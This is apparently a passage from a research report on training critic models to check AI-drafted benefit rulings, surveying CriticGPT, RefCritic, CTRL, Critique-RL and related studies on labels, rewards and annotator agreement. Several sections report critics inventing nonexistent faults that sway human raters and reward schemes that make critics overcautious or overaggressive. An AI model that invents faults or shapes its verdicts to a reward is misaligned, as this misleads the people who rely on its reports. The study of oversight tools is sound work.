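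The trained model, which had 8 billion parameters, found the recorded weakness in about 58 of 200 security-related cases when given five attempts at each. The untrained version found 18 and GPT-4o found 29. Training included background documents as well as expanded reasons, so the whole gain cannot be credited to the expanded reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model, soon surpassed the trained model, finding 128 with no special training. An agency that trains a critic should therefore expect to compare it with each new general model and sometimes to retire it.

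Expanded reasons can also be wrong. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the expert's summary says an element "is defined in" a container called anyExt. The expanded version recommends removing the element from that container, which seems to reverse the expert's correction. If the agency expands "insufficient evidence of mobility problems" in this way, the model may invent a reason no official had. Experts should check a sample of the expansions against the files. The agency should also test the critic against the original reasons, as Dong and colleagues did.

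A longer rationale may still not give the real reason for a decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that researchers had secretly switched. An official might form an impression during an interview, decide to refuse, and then look for a medical report to cite. A critic trained on such rationales learns which reports officials cite when they refuse, and may accept any draft that cites one. Stock phrases are a warning sign. A sentence that appears equally often in refusals the tribunal upheld and refusals it reversed does not indicate whether a refusal is sound.

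Experts also disagree about which facts matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) had two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right at issue, the specialists predicted the outcome and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction. Agreement between their highlights, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. This is a strict test, because two lawyers can have the same reason in mind and highlight different sentences. Xu and colleagues found that disagreement came mainly from missing legal context, such as which part of an article the applicant relied on. The agency may therefore get more consistent reasons if it asks experts about one rule at a time.

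Xu and colleagues also point out that the statement of facts in a judgment is a summary written by court staff, who decide how to frame it. The summary in a benefits ruling may likewise leave out evidence that did not fit the result. The critic should therefore train on the claimant's original file.

Training a critic on verdicts alone and then extracting its reasons from the text would be simpler, but the reasons may be inadequate. Namazov and colleagues tested this approach on the same court's cases. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small, older language model, to predict violations from the facts, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two automatic techniques to pick out the words on which each prediction depended. A legal expert reviewed the extracts for ten cases, judging whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one. The extracts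 failed on both counts in nine cases with one technique and seven with the other.

Many of the extracts were stray dates or sentence fragments. A second legal expert chose fewer, longer passages, which were far more often sufficient. The sample is small, and a modern critic would at least write its reasons in full, readable sentences. But the experiment shows that a model can predict a court's decisions fairly well without giving reasons that a lawyer would accept.

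### When the rules change

A decision that was correct when an official made it may be wrong under today's rules. Suppose an archive covers six years of decisions. For the first four years, claimants qualified if they could not walk 50 metres, and then the legislature lowered the limit to 20 metres. Someone who can walk 30 metres used to qualify and no longer does. If claims arrive at a steady rate, about two-thirds of the archive's decisions on such people will be awards, so a critic trained on these decisions without their dates would object to correct refusals.

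Standards and laws can change a lot. 3GPP's standards grew from 117,951 pages in Release 15 to 195,752 in Release 18. The Hong Kong verifier's training data span more than a century of law.

Decisions made before a rule change are still useful training data, because most of a file's evidence and many of its rules stay the same. The agency can attach to each file the text of the rules that applied on the date of the decision, so that the critic learns to apply the rules it is given. When the critic is in use, it is given the current rules. Where a change affects the result, experts can re-decide a sample of old files under the new rule. The critic should then be tested on the agency's most recent decisions, because a random mixture of years would hide failures on the new rules.

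Appeal labels are scarcest just after a rule changes. If the delay were close to the British average of 37 weeks, the agency would have few reversals under the new rule for most of its first year. A tribunal may also reinterpret an old rule, making refusals that looked sound for years doubtful.

Some checks should not depend on training. *LawThinker* (2026) describes a legal AI system whose verifier looks up cited articles in an authoritative database and uses a language model for questions such as whether a law is relevant to the facts. At the agency, a program could confirm that each quoted rule is still in force, and staff could update the program's database on the day the law changes.

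### A critic trained on sparse real outcomes

The closest published test of this approach is *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), in which Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a critic on records of people working with OpenHands, an AI system that writes and edits code. Like the agency, they had a large archive in which few items had an outcome label.

They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 *segments*, each running from a user's request to the system's report that it had finished. They then measured success by whether the project accepted, or merged, the set of changes the segment contributed to, and by *code survival*, the share of the segment's added or changed lines that remained in the final merged version. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label. Similarly, the agency's 1,800 reversals cover 3% of its decisions.

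Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric with 24 features to learn from the remaining segments. Thirteen describe faults in the system's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two concern technical failures. OpenAI's o3 model filled in the rubric for each segment without seeing the outcome. The researchers then trained a critic with 4 billion parameters to predict o3's rubric entries and, where a label existed, the outcome.

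The table gives the AUROC for each critic on real segments kept out of training, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training data | Predicting merges | Predicting code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and rubric | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Training on benchmark tasks, where automatic tests decide success, did not help predict what happened in real projects. This is the firmest result and a good reason to train and test a critic on the organisation's own cases. Incomplete work lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points on the two benchmarks but made almost no difference in real use. A request to undo the work was a better sign of trouble, as the survival rate was 13 points lower when there was such a request.

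OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), an article by the developers, treats the gap between 0.58 and 0.69 as evidence that code survival is a better training signal than merging. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two critics were tested on predicting different kinds of label. Without the rubric, their scores were almost equal. The rubric lowered the score for merges and raised the score for survival in only one of three ways of using the survival labels. The other two scored 0.51 and 0.54. The best critic's test had 1,083 segments, so chance alone could move its score by about 0.03 in either direction.

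A score of 0.69 is also too low for a critic that approves decisions alone. The reported precision and recall imply that 60% of the segments the critic accepted had succeeded, compared with about 54% of all segments, and that the critic accepted roughly two-thirds of the failures. At that rate, a critic at the benefits agency would catch only about a third of the wrong rulings.

The critic was more useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues tested this on 148 benchmark tasks where eight attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 included both successes and failures. Picking the attempt the critic scored highest solved 73.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without the rubric. When all four attempts at a task came from one model, the gain over a random choice was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and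 2.6 for Opus, so some of the larger gain may come from recognising the stronger model's work. The rubric made the critic more consistent, since the version without it gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.1 on Opus's.

The agency could write a similar rubric for rulings. It might cover whether the draft mentions every medical report, gives a reason for preferring one report over another, and applies the right version of each rule. A language model could fill in the rubric for all 60,000 files, and experts would check a sample. The agency would then need to test each item against its re-decided files, because a fault that looks serious may have little connection with wrong decisions.

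### The missing comparison

A brief search of preprints found no study that directly compares self-critique with a critic trained on an institution's past decisions and written reasons. The search did not cover medicine or finance separately, so one may exist in those fields.

The closest experiments each lack part of the comparison between a trained critic and self-critique. Shi and colleagues trained a verifier on court judgments, but their main results include no system that checks its own work. Wang and colleagues also report no results for self-critique. Dong and colleagues compared a trained critic with untrained models, but tested them all on documents written by people. *LawThinker* argues that self-reflection fails because the model cannot access outside facts and is reasoning in the same context that produced the error. Its verifier uses a separate prompt and a set of tools, and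 is not trained on past decisions. An agency could copy that design without labeling any files, so a critic trained on its past decisions should have to outperform a prompted checker with the same tools.

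## Labelling errors for a critic to learn from

The few mistakes marked in the benefits agency's archive were made by officials, not by the model that now writes the drafts. To train a critic, the agency will probably have to pay people to mark the model's errors or insert new ones into correct drafts.

### Critiques written by people

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the first large attempt in 2022. Their models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Contractors read the summaries, described each flaw separately and rated its severity from minor to critical. For this task alone, the training set had 15,277 critiques, 31,279 labels for whether a summary had any flaw, and 41,724 judgments of whether a model's critique was valid and helpful. One model learned both to write summaries and to criticise them, so this was self-critique improved by training.

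The critiques helped people find flaws. When contractors deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, unaided readers found it 27% of the time, and readers who saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. The contractors who wrote the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the reported flaws valid in both groups (73% without help and 71% with it), which suggests that the assisted readers didn't report more flaws just by accepting bad critiques.

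The models also seemed to recognise flaws that they did not state. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The other used people's judgements of whether the flaw the model described was real and how severe it was. The first method chose better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

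That reading is plausible, but Saunders and colleagues mention another. A model might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries are often flawed, and mark a summary down without being able to identify the flaw. The difference also varied by task, appearing in a logic puzzle but reversing in addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. The agency should therefore collect a verdict as well as a critique, and show an official a draft that scores badly even if the critique names no convincing fault.

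### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique code instead of summaries, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They trained it in four steps and added a search at inference time.

1. **Tampering.** Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written to insert subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
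2. **Ranking.** The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The ratings covered whether a critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained trivial or invented complaints, and how good it was overall.
3. **Reward model.** A second model learned to predict the overall rankings.
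4. **Reinforcement learning.** The critic then trained against the reward model's scores.
5. **Search.** The critic had to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It wrote several continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated the process for four rounds. The program then chose among 28 critiques by adding a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, which caught more bugs but included more spurious complaints.

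In one example of tampering, a function should create several separate empty lists, but the altered version repeats a single list, so a change to one entry changes them all. The code still runs, and a quick reader could easily miss the difference. An assessor at the agency could similarly alter a ruling to cite a medical report that a later one had replaced.

Going by the published token counts, there were about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. Tampering ensured that the critic's training data included many serious bugs, and it gave contractors something definite to check. The contractors agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented problem.

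Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model. The shortage of severe bugs in unmodified code could also have contributed. This comparison used GPT-4 in place of human raters, so it is less reliable than the main results.

### Training rather than independence

CriticGPT remains the clearest controlled case because it and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint. Prompting ChatGPT to criticise code from ChatGPT is close to self-critique in a fresh context. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, and to human-written ones 63% of the time.

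The researchers compared versions of both critics at several sizes on planted bugs. A rough extrapolation suggests that matching CriticGPT by scale alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computation used in a model's initial training on text). This estimate excludes the benefit of search.

These gains came from teaching a model to criticise, not from a different developer or different initial training, so they are evidence for training but little evidence about independence. The extra training may have made the two models' errors less alike, but McAleese and colleagues do not report how often both missed the same bug. Their test sets could not have settled this anyway, because they left out any ChatGPT mistakes that people tend to miss. People had created the planted bugs, and a person had already caught every natural one.

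The estimate of 30 times also applies only to the kind of bug that dominated training. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received more training. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious complaints than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

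The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably helped both by selecting suspicious answers and by pointing out their faults. But some contractors may also have believed critiques that described nonexistent faults, so the difference may not consist entirely of real errors.

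CriticGPT invented fewer faults than ChatGPT but many more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call the remaining rate "still quite high". Contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer invented faults than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided contractors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented fault. At the agency, an assessor should therefore decide whether a draft is wrong before reading any model's critique of it.

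Critiques from an early critic also made no significant difference in a harder test. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The researchers had drawn many samples to find solutions that were hard to tell apart, and a single critique may not have been enough to find the bugs.

OpenAI has since replaced this design. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment and presents a newer reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. That access made GPT-5 a better reviewer, and dedicated training improved it further. The reviewer is again the same underlying model as the generator. It found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, which could mean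 that the reviewer and generator share blind spots, or that the model's bugs are harder to find.

### Labels for individual steps

A critic learns more from a label that locates an error than from one that only says the answer is wrong, but locating the error takes longer. In mathematics, researchers often mark only the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of error-finding, explains why with the example of a solution that calculates *x* as 2 when it should be 3. Later steps may follow valid rules and still give wrong values, so it is unclear whether to call them errors.

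In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared human and automatic step labels for training a critic. They first trained a small Qwen model to imitate about 4,500 long critiques written by a larger model. The larger model had criticised each step of a solution and then its own critique, and the researchers kept only solutions where the final verdicts matched human labels. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise. One version used 40,700 human-labelled solutions, and the other used 14,200 with automatic labels.

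The automatic labels came from sampled continuations. To test a step, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a model finish the problem several times. For example, if most continuations from steps 1 and 2 reach the right answer, but none from step 3 or any later step does, step 3 is labelled the first error. The researchers discarded wrong solutions that did not show such a clear break. They kept a solution with a right final answer only if more than half of the continuations from every intermediate step succeeded.

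The first column of results gives the average F1 over six test sets. This F1 differs from the one used for planted errors in Song's experiments. It combines the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions, where it must name the first false step, with its accuracy on correct solutions. The other columns give those two accuracies for one of the test sets, PRM800K.

| Critic | Average F1 | First error located in wrong solutions | Right solutions accepted |
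|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.1 | 15.2% | 81.7% |
| After imitating 4,500 critiques | 54.1 | 35.0% | 76.3% |
| Then 14,200 automatic labels | 63.5 | 45.4% | 72.5% |
| Then 40,700 human labels | 67.1 | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Automatic labels produced most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Human labels did better, but there were almost three times as many, so the difference could come from quantity as well as quality. The "automatic" critic had also learned from critiques checked against human labels, so the experiment does not show how well a critic would do without any human labels.

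Feedback from the critic trained on human labels also helped a much larger Qwen model revise its solutions to 500 problems, raising accuracy from 77% to 82%. Feedback from the untrained critic lowered it to 76.2%.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between the two kinds of label. The researchers trained models to score each step, then tested them on ProcessBench using the same F1 measure.

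| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| A larger model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 |

The human labels gave the best results with less than a third of the data. However, the human set contained different problems and solutions from the other two. The judge's labels and those from continuations can be compared more cleanly because they cover the same solutions. DeepCritic's stricter filtering and its initial training on critiques may explain why its automatic labels did relatively well.

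Continuations are noisy because they measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, not whether the last step was correct. A model may repair an earlier mistake and succeed, or make a new mistake after a correct step and fail. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise mainly to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that wrong steps look better than they are when that model reflects on its work and corrects it.

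Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping only solutions where the judge and the continuations agreed on the location of the error. This kept about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The ranking changed when they used their step-scoring models to choose the best of eight answers. The model trained on continuation labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%), and neither beat a simple majority vote (66.2%). An organisation that wants a critic to locate faults should therefore test it on that task rather than on choosing answers.

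Sampled continuations need a known right answer to show which ones succeeded, and the agency rarely has one. It could use the recorded decision, but then the labels would repeat the archive's mistakes. Even when the right decision is known, a ruling that can only be "award" or "refuse" is easy to get right by chance. If continuations from a faulty paragraph chose between the two at random, at least one of eight would be right more than 99% of the time, so a rule that requires every continuation to fail would almost never mark the paragraph as wrong. The method therefore suits the agency's income calculations better than its disability judgments.

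### How far labellers agree

People usually agree more often on whether an answer contains an error than on where the error is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators reviewed 18 model-written solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They placed the error at exactly the same step only 43% of the time, and within one step of each other 64% of the time.

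Longer records can be even harder to label. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looked for the step where an AI agent's long task first went wrong. Only 40% of pairs of annotators picked the same step, and in about a quarter of pairs their choices were 46 or more steps apart. *LSR-Ben* (2026) reports that all three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of its items, depending on the subject. But its annotators had passed a competency test and could skip unfamiliar problems, and the benchmark includes only items on which at least two of them agreed.

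Some disagreements come from unclear instructions. Yeadon and colleagues found through discussion that exploratory reasoning, such as trying an approach and abandoning it, caused the most disagreement. They decided to count a false claim as an error even if the solution later drops it, but not a sound attempt that leads nowhere. They also stopped asking about the type of error and the coherence of the reasoning, because the answers carried little information. The agency would need similar rules for rulings that omit a medical report or reach the right result for a bad reason.

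Raw agreement can be as misleading for assessors as it is for models. If two assessors each mark 10% of drafts as wrong and agree on 90% of all drafts, Cohen's kappa is only 0.44. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which labels defects in the work of coding agents, is a useful example of what to report. Two people labelled each case independently, with raw agreement of 83% and a kappa of 0.65, and a third person then settled disagreements. Agreement was higher for defects visible in one place, such as a repeated step, than for those involving the whole procedure.

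A language model could supply some of the labels, but it should not see the recorded decision. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models solutions that contained errors and ended in wrong answers. When the prompt presented the wrong answer as correct, the share of solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the prompt gave the true answer. Giving the true answer did not measurably help models find faulty reasoning behind a right conclusion. A model that sees the recorded decision while labelling rulings may therefore just check whether each ruling matches it.

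### What the agency should label

The agency needs natural errors, meaning those in drafts by its own generator. CriticGPT's omissions show how a critic can overlook types of error that are rare among planted ones. Even planted errors that resemble natural ones may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a multiplication experiment in which models were trained on about 100,000 planted wrong steps. These covered nearly all the mistakes the models made naturally, but the models still failed to learn to correct themselves. The experiment tested self-correction during problem solving, not the training of a separate critic, so it is only indirect evidence against relying on planted errors.

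Suppose assessors review 2,000 random new drafts, enough to find about 200 wrong ones, and for each draft either write a critique or record that they found no fault. CriticGPT's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. At that pace, 2,000 critiques would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The actual total could be quite different. A few very long cases would raise the average above the median, and a thick medical file may take longer to review than a short program. Simpler material takes less time. OpenAI puts the time to evaluate a summary in its 2022 study at about 10 minutes, and at that rate 2,000 reviews would take about 330 hours. The agency should time its assessors on 50 files before it sets a budget.

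Having two independent assessors for every draft would double the time to about 3,330 hours. If a third assessor had to settle 17% of drafts, as in ProcCtrlBench, that would add about 280 hours. It would take less time to have a second person review only the drafts that the first person marked as wrong, plus a random fifth of all drafts to measure agreement. Some missed errors would remain among the drafts labelled right.

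Assessors must read about ten drafts to find one natural error, which takes more than eight hours. Planting errors in copies of the correct drafts is a faster way to add examples, though McAleese and colleagues do not report how long tampering took. The 200 natural errors can guide which kinds of mistake to plant. Each altered draft also forms a pair with its original, so the critic can learn from the difference between them. The assessors must first confirm that the original was right, since otherwise the "correct" half of the pair may contain an unnoticed error.

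Another way to find natural errors is to have an existing critic select drafts for review. CriticGPT's result of 24% against 6% suggests that this could save a lot of reading. But it finds only errors that the existing critic can flag, so the agency should use it to supplement the random sample.

For each wrong draft, the label should identify the faulty passage, the evidence or rule that shows the fault, and how serious it is. Marking only the first error works for a mathematical proof, but a ruling may have two unrelated faults, such as a misread income figure and an ignored medical report. Assessors should mark both, but not a later paragraph that is wrong only because it relies on one of them. The training set should also include right drafts, because a critic trained only on wrong ones can do well in training by always objecting.

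Finally, the agency should set aside about half of the natural errors, and a random share of the correct drafts, before training begins. That leaves only about 100 natural errors to train on, so most of the errors the critic learns from would be ones the assessors planted. Its score on the natural errors set aside would show whether it had learned to spot more than planted errors.

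## Training a critic on whether its verdicts and advice prove right

The benefits agency would have only about 100 natural errors to train on, and an assessor might need 50 minutes to write one critique. A less labor-intensive method has the critic write its own critiques and rewards those that lead to a correct verdict or a better revision. A person or program must still identify which drafts are wrong, but nobody has to write example critiques.

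### Good verdicts with poor advice

Imitating finished critiques has a weakness even when examples are plentiful. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write critiques of mathematics solutions, then discarded the critiques with wrong verdicts, leaving about 10,000. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models to imitate these, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and one that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's R1. Each critic judged its own base model's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, and the base model then revised its work.

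| Generator | Checker | Correct verdicts | Right answers before revision | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Itself, untrained | 51.8% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Critic trained by imitation | 80.6% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning model | Itself, untrained | 71.5% | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| Reasoning model | Critic trained by imitation | 78.9% | 49.2% | 51.4% |

The trained critics judged answers more accurately than self-critique did, but their advice barely improved the answers. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached a correct verdict through faulty reasoning, and that they pointed to errors without explaining how to fix them. The 80.6% score is less impressive than it looks because Qwen's solutions were wrong about 86% of the time. On a typical mix of those solutions, a critic that rejected everything would have scored higher.

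### A reward in place of example critiques

Reinforcement learning replaces the example critiques with a loop:

1. The generator drafts an answer to a question whose right answer is known.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the draft, each with a verdict.
3. The generator revises the draft several times in response to each critique.
4. A program scores every critique.
5. Training makes the critiques that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable, and the loop starts again with new drafts.

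Only the critic's weights change. Tang and colleagues used two rewards. The *verdict reward*, *V*, is 1 if the critic's verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. The *revision reward*, *R*, is the share of revisions that are right. It counts only when the draft was wrong and the critic rejected it. The total is

*V* + *λ*·*R*,

where *λ* sets the weight given to revisions. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the draft is wrong. A critique that rejects it and leads to six right revisions out of eight earns 1.75. A vague rejection that leads to two right revisions earns 1.25, and an approval earns nothing.

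Tang and colleagues drew on about 120,000 problems and kept at most one right and one wrong solution to each, so a critic could not do well by always giving the same verdict. The revision reward requires 64 revisions per draft, eight for each of eight critiques, so they trained on verdicts alone for the first 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300. The table shows the share of answers that were right after Qwen2.5-14B revised them once.

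| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward only, with extended training | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The verdict reward, which doesn't measure whether the advice helps, produced roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement over imitation. A likely reason is that the generator revises only the drafts the critic rejects, so with more accurate verdicts it revises the drafts that need it. With the reasoning model, the full method scored 56.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.0% for self-critique in the same set of tests. Most of that gain also appeared before the revision reward was introduced, and the revision reward brought no improvement on the other two tests.

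The critics also became better at locating errors, although their training used no labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, training raised the Qwen model's F1 score from 49.7 to 68.0 and the reasoning model's from 68.8 to 77.1.

If every critique of a draft earns the same reward, none is above average and the critic learns nothing from that draft. Xie and colleagues describe this as a benefit, because it concentrates training on problems where the critique makes a difference. But it also limits how well training can correct shared blind spots. If the agency's critic never notices a certain misreading of the rules, drafts that contain the misreading will not teach it to. Rewards strengthen abilities that the critic already shows some of the time. To learn others, it may need an example critique written by a person, or evidence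 it did not have before.

### When only the revision counts

Xie and colleagues' critic for code, CTRL, was rewarded according to whether the revised program passed its tests, with no separate reward for its verdict. The generator and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the training set contained 18,820 competition problems. The critic first learned to imitate critiques that the model had written while seeing test results. The critic itself did not see those results, so it had to learn to find the faults from the code. The table gives results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems.

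| Source of the critique | Programs that pass | Right first drafts that revision spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.9% | None |
| Self-critique | 8.4% | 23% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.4% | 38% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 11% |
| Self-critique with test results | 11.8% | 0% |

Training the critic by imitation again improved its verdicts but not the revised programs, while reinforcement learning made its advice useful. However, an untrained model that could see the test results did just as well as the trained critic, so an organisation that can give its critic better evidence should try that before training it.

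The trained critic would still be a poor basis for automatically rewriting the agency's rulings. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, 78% of first drafts were right, which is closer to the agency's 90%. Revising programs on the trained critic's advice fixed about 11% of the wrong ones and spoiled about 1.8% of the right ones. At those rates, the agency would fix 110 wrong rulings and spoil 165 right ones. Self-critique would do more net damage, fixing about 157 and spoiling about 404.

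The trained critic's advantage over self-critique was also small with a stronger generator, GPT-4o. Average accuracy over three sets of problems was 43.5% for first drafts, 44.4% after self-critique and 44.8% after advice from the trained critic. On one of the three, LiveCodeBench, self-critique did better (34.8% against 33.4%).

Rewarding a critic only for the revisions it leads to can also teach it bad habits. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such rewards on a small Qwen model solving school mathematics problems. When the reward was 1 for any right revision, the critic became too cautious and learned to leave answers alone, which preserved right answers but repaired few wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and spoiled more right answers. Each reward made the critic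 better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

Xi and colleagues solved this in two stages, much as Tang and colleagues did. The critic learns first from the verdict reward, then from both rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. Using Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, 85.2% of verdicts were correct and 58.4% of answers were right after revision. When they reran CTRL's method on the same data, the figures were 71.4% and 53.9%.

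The two studies disagree about which reward contributes more. In Xi and colleagues' test with a smaller model, leaving out the second stage lowered performance by 2.7 percentage points, while leaving out the first lowered it by only 1.0. Leaving out a stage also shortened the training, so the comparison is rough. The evidence supports using both rewards but doesn't show how much weight to give each.

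### Training the critic or the generator

An organisation with the resources to train a critic this way could train the generator instead. Xi and colleagues compared these options using Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. One of the methods they tested was SCoRe, which trains a single model to answer a question and then correct its own answer.

| Use of the training | Right final answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
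| No further training, no critic | 45.7% | Not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning for the generator | 49.8% | Not applicable |
| One model trained to correct itself (SCoRe) | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Separate critic, imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Separate critic, two-stage reinforcement learning | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Training a separate critic clearly worked better than training the generator to answer. The critic's procedure uses three responses (a draft, a critique and a revision), so a fair comparison gives the trained generator three answers too. A majority vote over three of its answers was right 52.4% of the time, and a vote over twelve was right 56.8% of the time, both below the 58.4% for the critic's procedure.

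The comparison with SCoRe is more important because it tests whether the critic needs to be a separate model. SCoRe learned from the same reasoning, critique and refinement examples, and the separate critic's final answers were only 1.9 points better. The difference in verdicts was much larger, and verdicts matter more to an agency that sends flagged cases to officials. However, the two checkers judged different answers, and the result comes from one small model and one kind of problem.

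### A judge in place of an answer key

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used RCO, a method that needs no answer key. A judge model compares each revision with the draft and scores it 1 if it is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. The critique's reward is the average of those scores.

The training set had 8,000 drafts by four Llama models, covering conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques, and the generator wrote five revisions based on each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared every revision with its draft twice, reversing their order the second time. Training one critic therefore required 320,000 comparisons and no human labels.

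GPT-4 then scored revisions of new drafts in the same way. The average was 72.6% when generators rewrote their own work without a critique, 75.8% with advice from an untrained Llama-3-8B critic and 84.3% after that critic was trained. Testing with a different judge reduces the risk that the critic had only learned what the first judge scores highly. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, provides a firmer check because the answers are known. Accuracy on it was 42.1% for first drafts, 54.4% after self-revision, 58.1% with the untrained critic and 71.0% with the trained one.

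Some of this gain may come from the critic solving the problems and passing on the answers, rather than from its criticism. Llama-3-8B, the critic, is better at mathematics than some of the generators it advised. Tang and colleagues screened their example critiques for such leaks. The critic was less likely to know the answers on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and there the trained critic reached only 30.1%, compared with 29.6% for self-revision.

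People also preferred the revisions that followed the trained critic's advice, choosing them in 49% of 200 cases and the untrained version's in 26.5%. Yu and colleagues trained another critic directly on a judge's preferences between critiques. People liked its critiques better than those of the untrained critics, but the revisions based on its advice were no better. An official at the agency may therefore find a critique convincing even when its advice is bad.

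### What the comparisons hold equal

All four methods beat self-critique on average, but few of the comparisons are on equal terms. In Self-Refine (third row below), a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers.

| Comparison | Same base model | Same training | Same work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCritic and self-critique | Yes | No, the self-critic had none | No, one critic's critiques grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens |
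| CTRL and self-critique | Yes | No, the self-critic had none | Same number of rounds |
| Critique-RL and Self-Refine | Yes | Same examples, but no reinforcement learning for Self-Refine | Same number of rounds |
| Critique-RL and SCoRe | Yes | Same examples, and both had reinforcement learning | No, Critique-RL adds a written critique |
| RCO and self-revision | No | No, the generators had none | No, self-revision skipped the critique |

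In the comparison with Self-Refine, which used Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the separate critic scored 75.9% and Self-Refine scored 71.4%. A second round of Self-Refine raised its score only to 72.7%. Most of these results show that a trained checker does better than an untrained one. Like the CriticGPT results, they provide little evidence on whether the checker should have its own weights, and the one comparison that tests this directly found a small difference in final answers.

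### One model for both jobs

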